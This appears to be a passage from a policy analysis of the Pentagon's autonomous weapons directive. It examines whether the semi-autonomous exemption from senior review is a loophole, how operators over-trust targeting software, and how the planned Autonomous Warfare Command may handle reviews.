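A defender of the rule could argue that it is working as intended. To avoid review by three senior officials, a program must give a person control over each target, which many critics of autonomous weapons have asked for. Semi-autonomous weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and design.

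The semi-autonomous category is arguably a loophole because no senior official checks whether the operator is really choosing the targets. Suppose the software suggests 100 targets, five of them wrong. A careful operator might reject four of the five, while a tired one who has learned to trust the software might reject one. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous in both cases. Research on the Patriot missile system suggests the second kind of operator is common, particularly when the software is usually right.

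An experiment could settle this disagreement for a given weapon. Testers could present suggestions at the speed expected in combat, include known mistakes, and count how many of the mistakes operators reject. If operators catch most of them, the selection step works as intended, but if they catch almost none, the weapon is autonomous in practice and ought to get the review. The directive does not require such a test for the exemption.

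Selecting a group of targets raises a different problem. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which the Air Force used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads over a column of vehicles, and each selects a vehicle to hit. It counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the column. Work argues that approving each warhead would take 40 operators and be hopeless in the few seconds available, and that requiring it could push commanders toward less precise weapons. He is right about this weapon, because it covers an area of only about 1,500 by 500 feet and each warhead searches for only a few seconds, so the situation is unlikely to change after the pilot's decision.

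The argument gets much weaker as the area and time grow. A drone that hunts for one battalion's vehicles across a whole district for two hours could arguably qualify for the same exemption, but the operator would know far less about what it would hit. Scharre distinguishes such cases by how much freedom a weapon has in time and space. The directive limits engagements on the same basis, but sets no maximum size for a "specific target group".

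Targets may also be chosen outside the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive's definition depends on the human's role in targeting, yet people still apply it by looking at the drone or missile. If software in a command post produces a list of targets and an officer approves it without reading it, ordinary missiles can attack everything on the list, and nobody would think of submitting those missiles for senior review.

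Jamming will make the selection step harder to keep. A drone that needs human permission to attack cannot engage new targets once it loses its link, and Horowitz cites electronic warfare in Ukraine as a reason the military needs weapons that can continue alone. As more programs face this problem, requests for senior review should increase. If the number of requests stays near zero while drones that work without a link enter service, the loophole explanation will look much more likely. Only the Pentagon and perhaps Congress would be able to check this.

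### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Many of these drones may soon belong to a new organization. In April 2026 Hegseth told a House committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026). The plan had become more ambitious by September 30, when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", and that Hegseth wanted to "fuse procurement with operations". A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

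Under a one-page memo of November 30, the team is to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, choose a nominee for commander by January 7, and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces and win "the cost exchange". If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

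Vincent doesn't mention the senior review in either article, but that is weak evidence about how the command will treat it. A one-page list of deadlines probably wouldn't include every policy the command has to follow, and the directive applies to all parts of the Pentagon, including new ones.

The command's way of working could still complicate the review. Hegseth wants operators and companies to change their equipment in fast cycles, with decisions and money closer to frontline units. If the command updated its drones every few weeks, it would have to decide each time whether the change was substantial enough to need a new review.

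A single command might also make the review easier to use. Scattered program offices have misunderstood the directive for years, but one large buyer could employ a few people who apply for approval regularly and know how to do it. The November memo gave the team until December 4 to send the forces its first implementation guidance, which would have been a good place to explain who will request reviews and who will decide when one is needed.
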